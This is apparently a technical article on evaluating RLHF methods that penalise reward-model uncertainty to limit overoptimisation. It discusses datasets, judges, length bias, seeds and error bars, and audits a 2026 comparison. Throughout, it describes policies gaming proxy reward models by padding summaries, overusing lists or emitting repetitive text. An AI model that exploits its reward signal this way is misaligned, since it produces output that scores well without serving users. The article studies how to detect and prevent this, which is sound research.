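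Accuracy on the validation set is also hard to compare between papers. Huang and colleagues found that the validation set contains 241 different pairings of summary-writing models, compared with 47 in the training set. Their 1-billion-parameter RMs ranked 50.8% of pairs correctly in one batch of the validation data and 77.1% in another. Matching RMs by accuracy, as recommended earlier, only works if every RM is tested on the same validation pairs.

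### Anthropic HH

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected the Helpful and Harmless data at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness part they asked for help and chose the better response. In the harmlessness part they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. The responses came from three sources:

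| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A 52-billion-parameter model before RLHF ("base") | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF policies, updated about weekly ("online") | 22,000 | 0 |

"Anthropic HH" can refer to different subsets of the dataset. Eisenstein and colleagues used only the 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons, while Zhang and colleagues, who introduced AdvPO, describe a dataset of 170,000 dialogues. The choice probably affects uncertainty penalties. The base subset contains no responses from an RLHF policy, so an ensemble of reward models trained only on it is more likely to disagree once RL begins. Combining the helpfulness and harmlessness data can also affect disagreement. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance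 on the other, so disagreement within an ensemble trained on both may partly reflect the conflict between helping and refusing.

HH also has no reference responses, so experimenters have to find their own SFT data. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned on the preferred responses, and Zhang and colleagues on conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. The two papers' KL divergences can't be compared because they are measured from different models. On TL;DR, a win rate can use the human-written summary as the opponent, but on HH the opponent is usually the SFT model or another arm.

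The HH labels also look noisier than the TL;DR labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 HH comparisons, though Bai and colleagues suspect this sample was unusually hard. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that labellers agreed with researchers 73% of the time on the TL;DR training data.

### Splitting the data

SFT, RM training and RL should each have their own prompts. The members of an RM ensemble are trained on the right answers to their training prompts, so they will tend to agree on them. Reusing those prompts for RL could make a penalty look useless even if it works on new prompts. Zhai and colleagues gave 20% of each dataset to SFT, 40% to the RMs and 40% to RL. In their tests with a gold RM, Zhang and colleagues used half of the preference data for the RMs and half for RL.

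HH should be split by conversation rather than by comparison, because a typical conversation supplies about four comparisons. With a random 95/5 split by comparison, nearly every test comparison would have another turn of the same conversation in the training set. TL;DR should be split by post for the same reason.

The main papers on penalised RLHF made these choices:

| Paper | Dataset | Policy | RMs | Preference labels | Judge |
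|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstein and colleagues | TL;DR | 770M | 220M to 3B | Human | Larger RM, PaLM 2 |
| Eisenstein and colleagues | HH (helpfulness) | PaLM 2 XXS | 220M to 3B | Human | Larger RM, PaLM 2 |
| Zhai and colleagues | TL;DR | 1.3B | 350M | 6B gold RM | The same gold RM |
| Zhai and colleagues | HH (helpfulness) | 7B | 7B | Human | 3B RM |
| Zhang and colleagues, gold-RM test | Both | 7B | 7B | 13B gold RM, 30% flipped | The same gold RM |
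| Zhang and colleagues, main test | Both | 7B | 7B | Human | GPT-4 and people |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm | 1.4B | 7M to 1.3B | 7B gold RM, 0% or 25% flipped | The same gold RM |

Some of the most favourable evidence for WCO and UWO comes from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback on instruction-following, rather than from the two standard tasks, summarisation and dialogue.

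### Gold labels or human labels

When a gold RM relabels the data, the experimenter knows exactly what the proxy RMs should have learned, but all the gold RM's quirks then count as quality. If it gives long summaries higher scores, the proxies should too, and a policy that pads its summaries improves by definition. Such experiments can test whether a penalty corrects errors caused by limited or noisy data, but not whether it corrects errors that RMs learn from human preference labels.

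Using human labels brings those errors back, but it also means that a separate RM used as the judge is only another fallible model. In the dialogue test of Zhai and colleagues, the "gold" RM was smaller than the RM under test. They chose it because it was trained on more data (HH plus another preference dataset). But a judge trained on HH may well make some of the same mistakes as other RMs trained on HH, which adds to the doubt about a result that already mixed several changes. Even on TL;DR, their gold RM was only 75% accurate on its test set.

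### Judges that share the policy's mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger RM as a judge. It was more accurate on held-out comparisons than any of the RMs used in training, at 79.5% on TL;DR and 71.5% on HH, but it was trained on the same preference data as they were. The RL runs showed more overoptimisation when judged by PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, with win rates falling as KL rose. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same data can overestimate performance.

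If the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward models, the policy that exploits those mistakes most will benefit most. That is usually the policy trained without the uncertainty penalty, so the judge may hide a real benefit of the penalty.

Training the judge on separate comparisons helps only partly. Bai and colleagues trained one RM on each half of their data, then used one to train the policy and the other to judge it. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples, after which the training RM gave higher scores than the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues object that both RMs came from models with the same pretraining, so the gap probably understates the problem.

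A prompted language model used as a judge has its own biases, including one for the order of the responses. Suppose people prefer arm A's response 60% of the time, but the judge picks whichever response comes first in 30% of pairs. Arm A scores 72% if its response always comes first and 42% if it always comes second. Randomising the order, as in *From r to Q*, gives 57%, which favours neither arm but understates A's lead. Judging each pair in both orders identifies the affected pairs, because the preferred response changes with the order, and the remaining pairs give 60%. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled eight verdicts in each order and took the majority of all 16.

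The judge's preferences may also differ from the RMs'. On the same preference data, GPT-3.5 agreed with Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter RMs 77% of the time and with their 2.8-billion-parameter RMs 73%, but with their 1-billion-parameter RMs only about 40%. That is worse than chance, although the 1-billion-parameter RMs matched the human labels on 63% of the validation pairs. A policy trained against such an RM could lose badly under this judge without having overoptimised. Checking agreement between the judge and the RM before any RL makes it possible to distinguish this mismatch from overoptimisation.

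GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are old models, and their agreement rates are little guide to how well a judge chosen in 2026 will perform. A newer judge is probably better, but it may have new stylistic preferences. The safest course is to have people label a few hundred pairs from the experiment, including some from overoptimised policies, and to measure the judge's agreement with them separately for each arm. Errors that favour each arm equally often only shrink the differences, but the comparison is biased if most errors favour the plain arm.

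### People as judges

Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to show overoptimisation on TL;DR. They trained policies against an early RM at several values of β and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less after heavy optimisation, and eventually the RM's scores were negatively correlated with their preferences.

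Human judgements are noisy, and more so when the responses are similar. In the TL;DR project, agreement ranged from about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons to about 65% for the weakest on the hardest, which were pairs of summaries from a single RL policy. Comparing a penalised policy with a plain one is probably closer to the hard end. If a judge picks the better response 73% of the time, regardless of which policy wrote it, a true win rate of 60% shows up as 54.6%. If the judge is right only 63% of the time, it shows up as 52.6%, which would take thousands of prompts to distinguish from an even split. Having several people judge each pair helps. On TL;DR, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

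### AdvPO's human-assisted results

Zhang and colleagues used both GPT-4 and human judges, after noticing that GPT-4 often changed its verdict when they swapped the order of the two responses. They accepted GPT-4's verdict if it picked the same winner in both orders, and otherwise had three people vote. They used 200 prompts from HH and 100 from TL;DR. The table gives AdvPO's win rate minus its loss rate against each opponent, in percentage points.

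| Opponent | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 11.0 | 57 |
| PPO with reference responses | 10.5 | 16 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 6.0 | 57 |
| PPO with the same uncertainty subtracted from each reward | 11.5 | 37 |
| UWO with three 3B RMs | 12.5 | 57 |
| UWO with three 7B RMs | 7.4 | 27 |
| LoRA ensemble in the style of UP-RLHF | 46.5 | 68 |

(The paper prints 10.0 instead of 10.5, but its own win and loss rates give 10.5.)

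On TL;DR, AdvPO leads plain PPO by 57 points, but it trains with good reference summaries that plain PPO doesn't use. When PPO uses them too, the lead falls to 16 points, or about 1.7 standard errors with 100 prompts. AdvPO without references loses to full AdvPO by the same 57 points as plain PPO does, which suggests that on TL;DR AdvPO's pessimism adds little unless references are available. On HH, where the references vary in quality, giving them to PPO makes almost no difference.

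Another row of the paper's results compares PPO with and without the uncertainty subtracted from each reward, which is a better test of a plain penalty. The penalised version led by 20 points on TL;DR and 6.5 on HH, or about 2.3 and 1.2 standard errors respectively. This is moderate evidence that the penalty helps on summarisation and weak evidence that it helps on dialogue.

The choice of checkpoints may have added to AdvPO's lead. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, apparently as scored by the proxy RM. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty was no longer rising. PPO's rule tends to select an overoptimised policy, so PPO might have done better under AdvPO's rule.

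The penalised baselines look weak as well. AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by 46.5 points on HH and plain PPO by only 11, so the LoRA ensemble would probably have lost to plain PPO, the opposite of what Zhai and colleagues reported for UP-RLHF. The AdvPO team took care, trying two versions of the LoRA ensemble and reporting the better one, but it is hard to tell whether the method or the reimplementation failed. UWO did much better with 7-billion-parameter RMs than with 3-billion-parameter ones, so the smaller margins of 7.4 and 27 points are the fairer ones to cite for AdvPO's win over UWO.

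### Mistakes that every reward model shares

Excessive length is the best-known mistake of this sort. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a TL;DR policy on the mean reward from five 770-million-parameter reward models, each pretrained separately. The summaries and the longest passages they copied from the posts both roughly doubled in length. In dialogue, about 8% of answers in the preference data contained a list, compared with roughly 50% of the trained policy's answers.

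RL turned slight tendencies in the reward models (RMs) into dominant habits that the preference data gives little reason for. Lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, and Huang and colleagues found a median length of 32 tokens for preferred summaries and 30 for rejected ones. Averaging the RMs didn't help because they had learned similar tendencies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles give reasonable uncertainty estimates near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate uncertainty far from the training data.

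A penalty on disagreement between reward models (RMs) might make habits such as padding worse. Suppose five RMs score a summary equally, and the policy can either pad it or add an important fact.

| Change to the summary | Change in the five scores | Mean | Variance | UWO, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| Important fact | 0.2, 0.6, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

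Mean aggregation favours the fact, but UWO favours the padding because it penalises disagreement, and the RMs disagree about the fact, which is hard to judge, while all making the same mistake about padding. Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these habits only for the mean and for single RMs, so we don't know whether this happens in practice. On dialogue, policies trained with only three of the five RMs used lists about half the time, so the RMs may have disagreed about lists enough for a penalty to have some effect.

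Average length, the share of answers with lists and the amount of copying are easy to measure in every arm and to plot against KL. If the penalised arm has shorter responses only because it has drifted less, the two arms' length curves will coincide.

### Comparing at equal length

Judges often prefer longer responses, so a difference in length can be mistaken for a difference in quality. The effect of length also depends on the judges' instructions. In the AdvPO evaluation, human annotators were told to favour concise summaries on TL;DR but more comprehensive answers on HH, while GPT-4 was told to ignore length on HH. The same change in length could help an arm on one task and hurt it on the other.

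Stiennon and colleagues already had a correction for length in 2020. They fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, in which the log-odds that people prefer policy A's summary to policy B's are

a + c · log(length of A / length of B)

Here, a is the difference in quality between the policies and c is the effect of length. Setting the length term to zero gives the win rate at equal length.

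Suppose the penalised arm's summaries are always 30 tokens long and the plain arm's 40, and that the penalised arm wins 45% of the time, which is a log-odds of −0.20. If c = 1, so that doubling the length doubles the odds of winning, the length term is log(30/40) = −0.29. That leaves a = 0.09, or a win rate of 52% at equal length. Because the correction turns a loss into a narrow win, c must be estimated carefully. It can't be estimated unless the length ratio varies between prompts.

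Correcting for length lowered the original TL;DR policies' win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 points, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy still won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) later made the problem much better known by showing that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. In 2024, the AlpacaEval benchmark adopted a length-controlled win rate that uses a similar regression, with an extra term for the difficulty of each instruction.

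The correction relies on some overlap in length between the two arms' outputs. Stiennon and colleagues restricted the reference summaries to 24–48 tokens partly to guarantee this. If one arm's outputs are twice as long as the other's on every prompt, the regression has to extrapolate, and retraining with a length limit is better. HH has no natural length limit, so the problem is worse there.

Comparing summaries at equal length can also mislead, because a longer summary may win by covering more of the post, and correcting for length then removes part of a real improvement. It is best to report the raw and length-corrected win rates together. If the penalised arm leads on only one of them, researchers should state which one when they claim an improvement.

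To test this directly, the experimenter can add an arm trained on the ensemble's mean reward minus a small fixed penalty per token, tuned so that responses are as long as the uncertainty-penalised arm's. If the new arm does equally well, the uncertainty penalty may be working mainly as a length penalty, which needs no estimate of uncertainty.

Differences in format can also create a gap between the arms. Suppose that, in both arms, answers with lists beat the SFT model 75% of the time and other answers 60%. If half of the plain arm's answers contain lists and a fifth of the penalised arm's do, the plain arm scores 67.5% and the penalised arm 63%. Weighting both arms to the same share of lists removes the gap. Whether to remove it depends on whether readers find the lists helpful, which the people who check the judge can also assess.

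### From one task to the other

An uncertainty penalty has to catch different errors in summarisation and dialogue. A TL;DR summary has a length limit and a single source post, which judges can check it against. A dialogue response may need outside knowledge, tact or a refusal. Bai and colleagues note that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, a mistake with no close equivalent in summarisation.

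Uncertainty estimates can also work on one task and fail on the other. Zhang and colleagues tracked uncertainty during PPO training, along with the gap between proxy and gold reward. These are the correlations between the two:

| Uncertainty estimate | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO's estimate from one 7B RM | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Three 7B RMs | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Three 3B RMs | 0.79 | −0.59 |

On TL;DR, the three smaller RMs tended to disagree less as the proxy became less accurate, so penalising their disagreement would have given little protection just when it was needed. The uncertainty still didn't rise steadily with five of these RMs. Someone who had tested them only on HH would have expected the penalty to work on TL;DR. Anything that rises steadily over a training run will correlate with a widening gap, so correlations near 1 are weaker evidence than they look, but the negative correlation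 on TL;DR is still a clear warning that the penalty could fail.

With the largest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, the penalty had little effect on TL;DR summarisation scores but seemed to do some harm on dialogue. A claim about RLHF in general needs results from both tasks, with separate tuning for each, and preferably from a more recent task as well.

### From small models to large ones

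Nearly all of this evidence comes from policies with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that extrapolating from small models could lead to wrong conclusions. In their experiments, RLHF made small models worse at standard language benchmarks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly improved.

On TL;DR, uncertainty penalties gave a small benefit in best-of-n, but it disappeared with the largest RMs that Eisenstein and colleagues tested. RMs of that size with the same pretraining still tended to overrate the same responses. Larger RMs may therefore make less of the random error that a penalty can catch, but just as much of the shared error that it misses. This is a guess based on three sizes of an old model family, so a team working at a much larger scale should test it, ideally with at least three RM sizes of its own.

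The qualitative lessons are likely to hold at larger scales. A judge trained on the same data will probably still be lenient, and length will still need checking. The best values of β and λ, the size of the gain and the KL at which quality peaks all depend on the models, and there is little reason to expect them to carry over.

TL;DR has been public since 2020 and HH since 2022, so recent models, including those used as judges, have probably seen parts of both in pretraining. The Reddit summaries are also easy to beat now. Huang and colleagues' best policy already did so nearly 80% of the time, and two stronger policies could both score well above 90%, making them hard to tell apart. A comparison run in 2026 should use newly written prompts for the final test and compare the arms' responses with each other or with a stronger model's.

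## Seeds, error bars and an audit of a 2026 comparison

Two training runs of the same arm with identical settings can end several points apart in win rate by chance. A gap between two arms is therefore evidence for one of them only if it is clearly larger than the gaps between runs of the same arm. Most RLHF papers train each arm only one to three times, which makes those within-arm gaps hard to estimate.

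### Five layers of randomness

Patterson and colleagues say that runs of the same RL algorithm differ mainly because they start from different random weights and happen to train on different data. In RLHF, both sources of variation enter at several stages, and the variation from each stage carries over into later ones.

- The SFT model depends on the order of its training data.
- The preference sample depends on which responses the SFT model happened to write and how the annotators labelled them.
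- The RM depends on the starting values of its scoring layer and the order of the comparisons.
- The RL run depends on the order of the prompts and on the responses that the policy samples.
- The final win rate depends on the evaluation prompts and on the one response that the policy writes to each.

Suppose these layers add variation to an arm's win rate, with standard deviations of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 2.2 percentage points respectively. The first four figures are invented, and the last is about right for 500 prompts. An experimenter repeats some of the layers three times, keeps the others fixed, and divides the standard deviation of the three results by √3 to get a standard error.

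| Layers repeated three times | Standard error reported | True standard error |
|---|---|---|
| RL run | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| RM and RL run | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| SFT model, preference sample, RM and RL run | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| All five | 2.8 | 2.8 |

Repeating only the RL run understates the standard error almost fourfold here. Extra RL seeds hardly help, because every run would still use the same reward model. Even with 100 seeds, the true standard error would be 4.3 points.

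In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues ran three PPO seeds for each method, but the ensemble methods used the same five RMs every time. They saw little variation between seeds, which shows that PPO was stable with those RMs. Another five RMs might have given a different result.

Repeating only the RL run is fine if the claim is about one particular RM, for instance when a team wants to know how to train against the RM it already has. If the claim is about a method, the repeats should also use new RMs, and preferably new preference samples and SFT models.

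If each arm gets six RL runs, it is best to spread them over as many RMs as possible. With the standard deviations above, and leaving out variance from the evaluation prompts, six runs on six separate pipelines give a standard error of 1.7 points. Two runs on each of three pipelines give 2.3, and six runs on a single pipeline give 3.8. Using more pipelines does require training more RMs.

### The error of a win rate

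For a single policy, the standard error from the choice of prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the win rate and n is the number of prompts. At a win rate of 50%, this error is 5.0 percentage points with 100 prompts, 2.2 with 512 and 1.1 with 2,000.

Two arms usually answer the same prompts, which makes their difference more precise. Let b be the share of prompts on which only arm A beats the reference and c the share on which only arm B does. The difference between the win rates is b − c, and its standard error is

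√([b + c − (b − c)²] / n)

Suppose A wins 60% of 512 prompts and B wins 47%. If their wins are independent, the share of prompts only A wins (b) is 0.318, the share only B wins (c) is 0.188, and the standard error of the difference in win rates is 3.1 points. If A and B tend to win on the same prompts, so that b is 0.20 and c is 0.07, the standard error falls to 2.2 points. This formula requires the verdicts for individual prompts, which papers rarely publish.

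Testing three seeds on the same 512 prompts still gives a sample of only 512 prompts. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from training and from sampling responses, but the prompts may still happen to favour one arm.

### The error of a difference with few seeds

With n seeds per arm and standard deviations s₁ and s₂ across seeds, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

√(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

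The usual 95% interval of about two standard errors either side is too narrow for small n, because three results give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times as large. Student's t-distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier:

| Seeds per arm | Multiplier for one arm's average | Multiplier for a difference, equal spreads |
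|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.78 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 2.10 |

If one arm's results vary much more than the other's, the multiplier for the difference is closer to the multiplier for a single average. Welch's t-test, which standard statistics packages include, calculates the right value.

Pairing the seeds can make a comparison far more precise. Suppose each of three seeds has its own SFT model and RM, which both arms share. If the plain arm scores 15, 21 and 27 and the penalised arm scores 55, 60 and 65, the standard error from the formula above is 4.5 points. But the differences are 40, 39 and 38, with a standard deviation of 1 and a standard error of only 0.6, because the large swings came from the shared models and cancel out. Even with the multiplier of 4.30 for three pairs, the interval is much narrower. Readers can do this calculation only if the paper lists the score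 for each seed.

As a rough rule, each arm needs 16·s²/g² seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of g points, where s is the standard deviation across seeds. If s is 5 points, a 5-point gap takes 16 seeds per arm. A 10-point gap takes four by this formula, but five or six in practice because the multipliers are larger for small samples.

### Auditing a table from 2026

Ono and colleagues published one of the more careful recent comparisons, which includes UWO as a baseline. Their own method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to a response whose advantage would flip sign if the RM's final layer changed slightly, and the weight can become negative.

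BSPO comes from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, which adds a second output to the RM that predicts how likely each token is in the preference data. If the policy generates a token whose predicted probability is too low, BSPO assigns it the lowest possible value and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged.

These are the end-of-training win rates of 1-billion-parameter Pythia policies against human-written TL;DR summaries. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

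| Arm | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7 ± 0.2% |
| Dr.GRPO (plain) | 21.0 ± 5.4% |
| UWO | 6.1 ± 3.6% |
| BSPO | 40.4 ± 1.2% |
| AdvPO | 47.0 ± 2.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 ± 2.0% |

A ± figure is easy to misread. Dividing these standard deviations by √3 gives standard errors, which for SignCert-PO is about 1.2. Another table, apparently for the same runs, gives ± 4.38 for the plain arm and ± 1.61 for SignCert-PO. Both are smaller than the standard deviations above by a factor of about √(3/2), which suggests that one table divides by n − 1 and the other by n. With three seeds, dividing by n − 1 makes the error bars 22% larger.

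The ± 0.2 for the SFT model also looks too small. With 512 prompts, each prompt accounts for 0.2 points, so the three SFT models won almost exactly the same number of comparisons. Chance alone would normally spread them by about 1.6 points, so their close agreement is probably a coincidence.

### Which gaps are secure

The next table applies Welch's test to the published figures.

| Comparison | Gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
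|---|---|---|---|
| Plain minus SFT | 5.3 | 3.1 | −8.1 to 18.7 |
| UWO minus SFT | −9.6 | 2.1 | −18.5 to −0.7 |
| UWO minus plain | −14.9 | 3.7 | −25.9 to −3.9 |
| AdvPO minus BSPO | 6.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 to 12.1 |
| SignCert-PO minus AdvPO | 13.0 | 1.9 | 7.6 to 18.4 |
| SignCert-PO minus plain | 39.0 | 3.3 | 27.2 to 50.8 |

SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO is secure, as is its much larger lead over the plain arm's final policy. The plain arm's lead over the SFT model is not secure, so we can't tell whether 2,000 steps of plain training improved the policy.

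SignCert-PO's small standard deviation may be due to luck, which is a reason for caution about its 13-point lead. The method has one setting of its own, a threshold that determines how many responses get a negative weight. Ono and colleagues tried six values, and the one they chose, 0.4, had both the highest win rate and the smallest spread. The other five had standard deviations of about 2 to 11 points. Pooling all six gives a standard deviation of about 7, which raises the standard error of the lead over AdvPO from 1.9 to 4.3 and widens the interval to roughly 4 to 22 points, still above zero.

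Ono and colleagues also inflated the score by choosing the threshold by its gold win rate on the evaluation prompts. With a pooled standard deviation of 7, the best of six equally good thresholds would gain about 5 points from luck. That is close to the worst case, because the thresholds clearly weren't equally good and AdvPO also gained something from its search over four values.

### What the comparison gets right

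The three seeds cover four of the five layers. For each seed, Ono and colleagues trained a new SFT model, sampled new preference data, trained a new RM and then ran RL. The plain arm's standard deviation of 5.4 points therefore estimates how much a complete rerun would vary on the same prompts. If they had repeated only the RL run, the error bars would probably have been narrower, but they would have left out variation from the earlier stages.

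They tuned the plain arm over six values of β with both smaller policies and used the same β for SignCert-PO. They also compared their final policy with a plain run stopped at its peak, and theirs led by 4.2 points, with a standard error of 1.6 and an interval of −0.3 to 8.7. So SignCert-PO probably beats the plain arm's peak, but three seeds are not quite enough to be sure. Even a tie would be a good result, because stopping at the peak requires gold labels and SignCert-PO doesn't.

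The researchers also rescored the same policies with Gemma 3 27B, a judge from a different model family. The win rates dropped to 43.7% for SignCert-PO, 25.1% for AdvPO, 21.9% for BSPO, 13.3% for plain and 3.5% for UWO, but the order stayed the same. SignCert-PO's lead over AdvPO grew to 18.6 points. AdvPO's lead over BSPO shrank to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 2.4, so the order of those two is uncertain.

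One ablation resembles a placebo arm. SignCert-PO's weight for a response is

1 − ε · (feature distance) / |advantage|

where the feature distance measures how unusual the response looks to the RM compared with others to the same prompt, and the threshold sets ε. If ε is 0.5 and the distance is 1, an advantage of 2 gets a weight of 0.75. An advantage of 0.2 gets −1.5, which turns mild encouragement into mild discouragement. At a threshold of 0.4, this reversal affects 40% of the responses in a batch.

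Ono and colleagues tested a version that ignores the feature distance and uses only the size of the advantage. It reached 54.3 ± 2.5%, a gain of 33 points over the plain arm, compared with 39 for the full SignCert-PO. Most of the benefit therefore comes from giving less weight to responses that score close to their group's average, rather than from detecting unusual responses. The feature distance adds 5.7 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 10.9.

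### A hole in the β grid

The six values of β were 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. The best for the plain arm on Pythia 1B was 0.01. That isn't at the edge of the range, so the grid passes the usual check, but the next value up is ten times larger and nothing in between was tested.

At β = 0.01 the plain policy reached a win rate of about 56% and then fell to 21%. If a larger β has the same effect as stopping earlier, as Gao and colleagues found, some value between 0.01 and 0.1 might have kept the policy near its peak, and the 39-point gap could be much smaller. Huang and colleagues used 0.05 on TL;DR, and Ziegler and colleagues used 0.03. Both used PPO, so their values may not transfer exactly to Dr.GRPO, but two extra runs at 0.03 and 0.05 would have made the test much stronger.

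Ono and colleagues tuned the larger policies less. For lack of compute, they fixed β at 0.005 for Pythia 2.8B and at 0.01 for Qwen2.5 3B, while SignCert-PO still had its threshold to tune. These results also come from single runs. If the standard deviation across runs is 5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 7, so a gap smaller than about 14 points could easily be noise.

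With Pythia 6.9B, the largest policy tested, plain training scored 87.3% and SignCert-PO scored 89.0%, with one seed each. If the two arms' wins are independent, sampling variation from the 512 prompts alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than the 1.7-point gap.

The same applies when only one side has a single seed. In one test, the researchers retrained the RM on the policy's own responses during plain training. The single run reached 57.6%, 2.4 points behind SignCert-PO without retraining. They rightly describe the two as matching, which also makes a plain optimiser with a fresher RM a serious competitor.

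### When an arm ends below its starting point

UWO finished 9.6 points below the SFT model it started from. This is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties, because any properly tuned arm can at least match its starting point. A large enough β holds the policy close to the SFT model, and an experimenter can always keep the checkpoint from step 0. A score well below the SFT model means the search for good settings failed or never took place.

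Patterson and colleagues call an algorithm fully specified when every setting is fixed and unspecified when settings are still open. The 6.1% applies to one fully specified version of UWO. Ono and colleagues list a search over β for plain training, over the threshold for SignCert-PO and over the size of the confidence region for AdvPO, but none over λ for UWO or the cut-off for BSPO. They wrote their own code for BSPO and AdvPO because they found no public implementation.

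Their UWO also differs from the original. It subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation instead of its variance, so a λ tuned for the original may not suit it. It uses three RMs (410 million parameters each) instead of five.

The size of the RMs doesn't seem to be the problem, since UWO with three 1-billion-parameter RMs scored 5.9% in a single run. That is 15 points below the plain arm, which is odd because the plain arm used the same size of RM and averaging rarely does harm. Either the penalty lowered the score or something else in the UWO arm went wrong. An arm with the same RMs and λ = 0 would have shown which, but the comparison didn't include one.

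A sample output gives a hint. Given a post about letting a girl down gently, the UWO policy wrote one sensible sentence and then repeated "help" over and over. The gold RM scored this at −16.6, compared with −8.6 for the plain policy's summary. Several faults could produce such text, and the training logs would help to tell them apart:

| Possible fault | What the logs would show |
|---|---|
| The RMs share a mistake | Their mean score rises, their disagreement stays low |
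| λ is too small | Both the mean score and the disagreement rise |
| λ is too large | The disagreement falls and takes the mean score down with it |
| β is too small or the run too long | The win rate climbs above 15.7% early on, then collapses |
| The code has an error | With λ = 0, the results don't match mean aggregation |

The third fault would fit the sample well. If the reward models all give repetitive text similarly low scores, a policy trained mostly to minimise their disagreement could learn to write it. Without the logs, this is only a guess.

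UWO did much better in Coste and colleagues' experiments, where it matched or beat the average single RM at every β they tried, with five RMs and a tuned λ. They studied ensembles directly, so their result is better evidence about UWO, although they used AlpacaFarm and PPO. In the paper that introduced BSPO, UWO and WCO both overoptimised with four RMs, but they were again baselines for someone else's method. The Pythia result shows only that one untuned version of UWO failed badly with Dr.GRPO on TL;DR.

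### Does the ranking hold elsewhere?

With Qwen2.5 1.5B as the policy, BSPO comes first instead of SignCert-PO. The threshold sweep for that model on TL;DR is less favourable to SignCert-PO than the one for Pythia:

| Threshold | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain (Dr.GRPO) | 21.0% | 66.9% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 66.0% |
| 0.2 | 30.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.25 | 42.8% | 64.1% |
| 0.3 | 49.8% | 63.7% |
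| 0.4 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 0.5 | 53.4% | 53.6% |

On Qwen, no threshold beats plain training, and the setting that worked best on Pythia loses 6.8 points. That loss is 2.8 standard errors, which isn't quite conclusive with three seeds. But the RM's accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 65.8% with plain training to 71.7% at a threshold of 0.5. Keeping the policy where the RM is accurate doesn't guarantee better summaries, because it may also keep the policy away from good ones.

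The most plausible explanation is that plain training didn't collapse on Qwen, so there was little for SignCert-PO to prevent. An uncertainty penalty would also have had little to prevent. A method that limits overoptimisation should gain most where the plain arm does worst. In those same cases, tuning the plain arm better would close most of the gap.

The amount of preference data matters at least as much as the method. The main results on Pythia use 116,000 pairs, one for each prompt. Ono and colleagues also generated larger sets and tuned β again for each:

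| Preference data | Plain | SignCert-PO, threshold 0.4 | SignCert-PO, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (three seeds) | 21.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 5× (one seed) | 63.3% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| 10× (one seed) | 55.3% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| 20× (one seed) | 64.1% | 43.0% | 56.1% |

Plain training with five times the data did about as well as SignCert-PO with the original amount, but SignCert-PO would be much cheaper for a team that pays for human labels.

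The last two rows give opposite results. At a threshold of 0.4, SignCert-PO leads by 22.7 points with ten times the data and trails by 21.1 points with twenty times the data. The researchers observed that the RM can overfit with this much data, which may explain part of the difference, and noise may explain much of the rest. If single runs vary as much as the three-seed results suggest, with standard deviations of 5.4 for plain training and about 7 for SignCert-PO, each of these gaps has a standard error of nearly 9 points.

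### A reporting form

Anyone who compares plain RLHF with a penalised variant could fill in this form and publish it with the results. A reader can also use it to check a finished paper.

| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Claim | Whether it concerns the penalty, the ensemble or the whole pipeline, and for which tasks and model sizes |
| Arms | Every arm, including the SFT model and the same ensemble with λ = 0; the reason for leaving either out |
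| Reward models | For each arm: base model, size, number of RMs, number of preference pairs, held-out accuracy |
| Reward rule | The exact formula, with λ; variance or standard deviation; how the RMs' scores share a zero point |
| KL term | β, the estimator, and whether it sits in the reward or the loss |
| Search | Every value tried for every setting in every arm; whether the best one lies at an edge or beside a wide gap |
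| Selection | The judge and prompts that decided the settings |
| Training | Responses generated, gradient updates and GPU-hours for each arm |
| Checkpoint | The stopping rule, and both the final and the best score for every arm |
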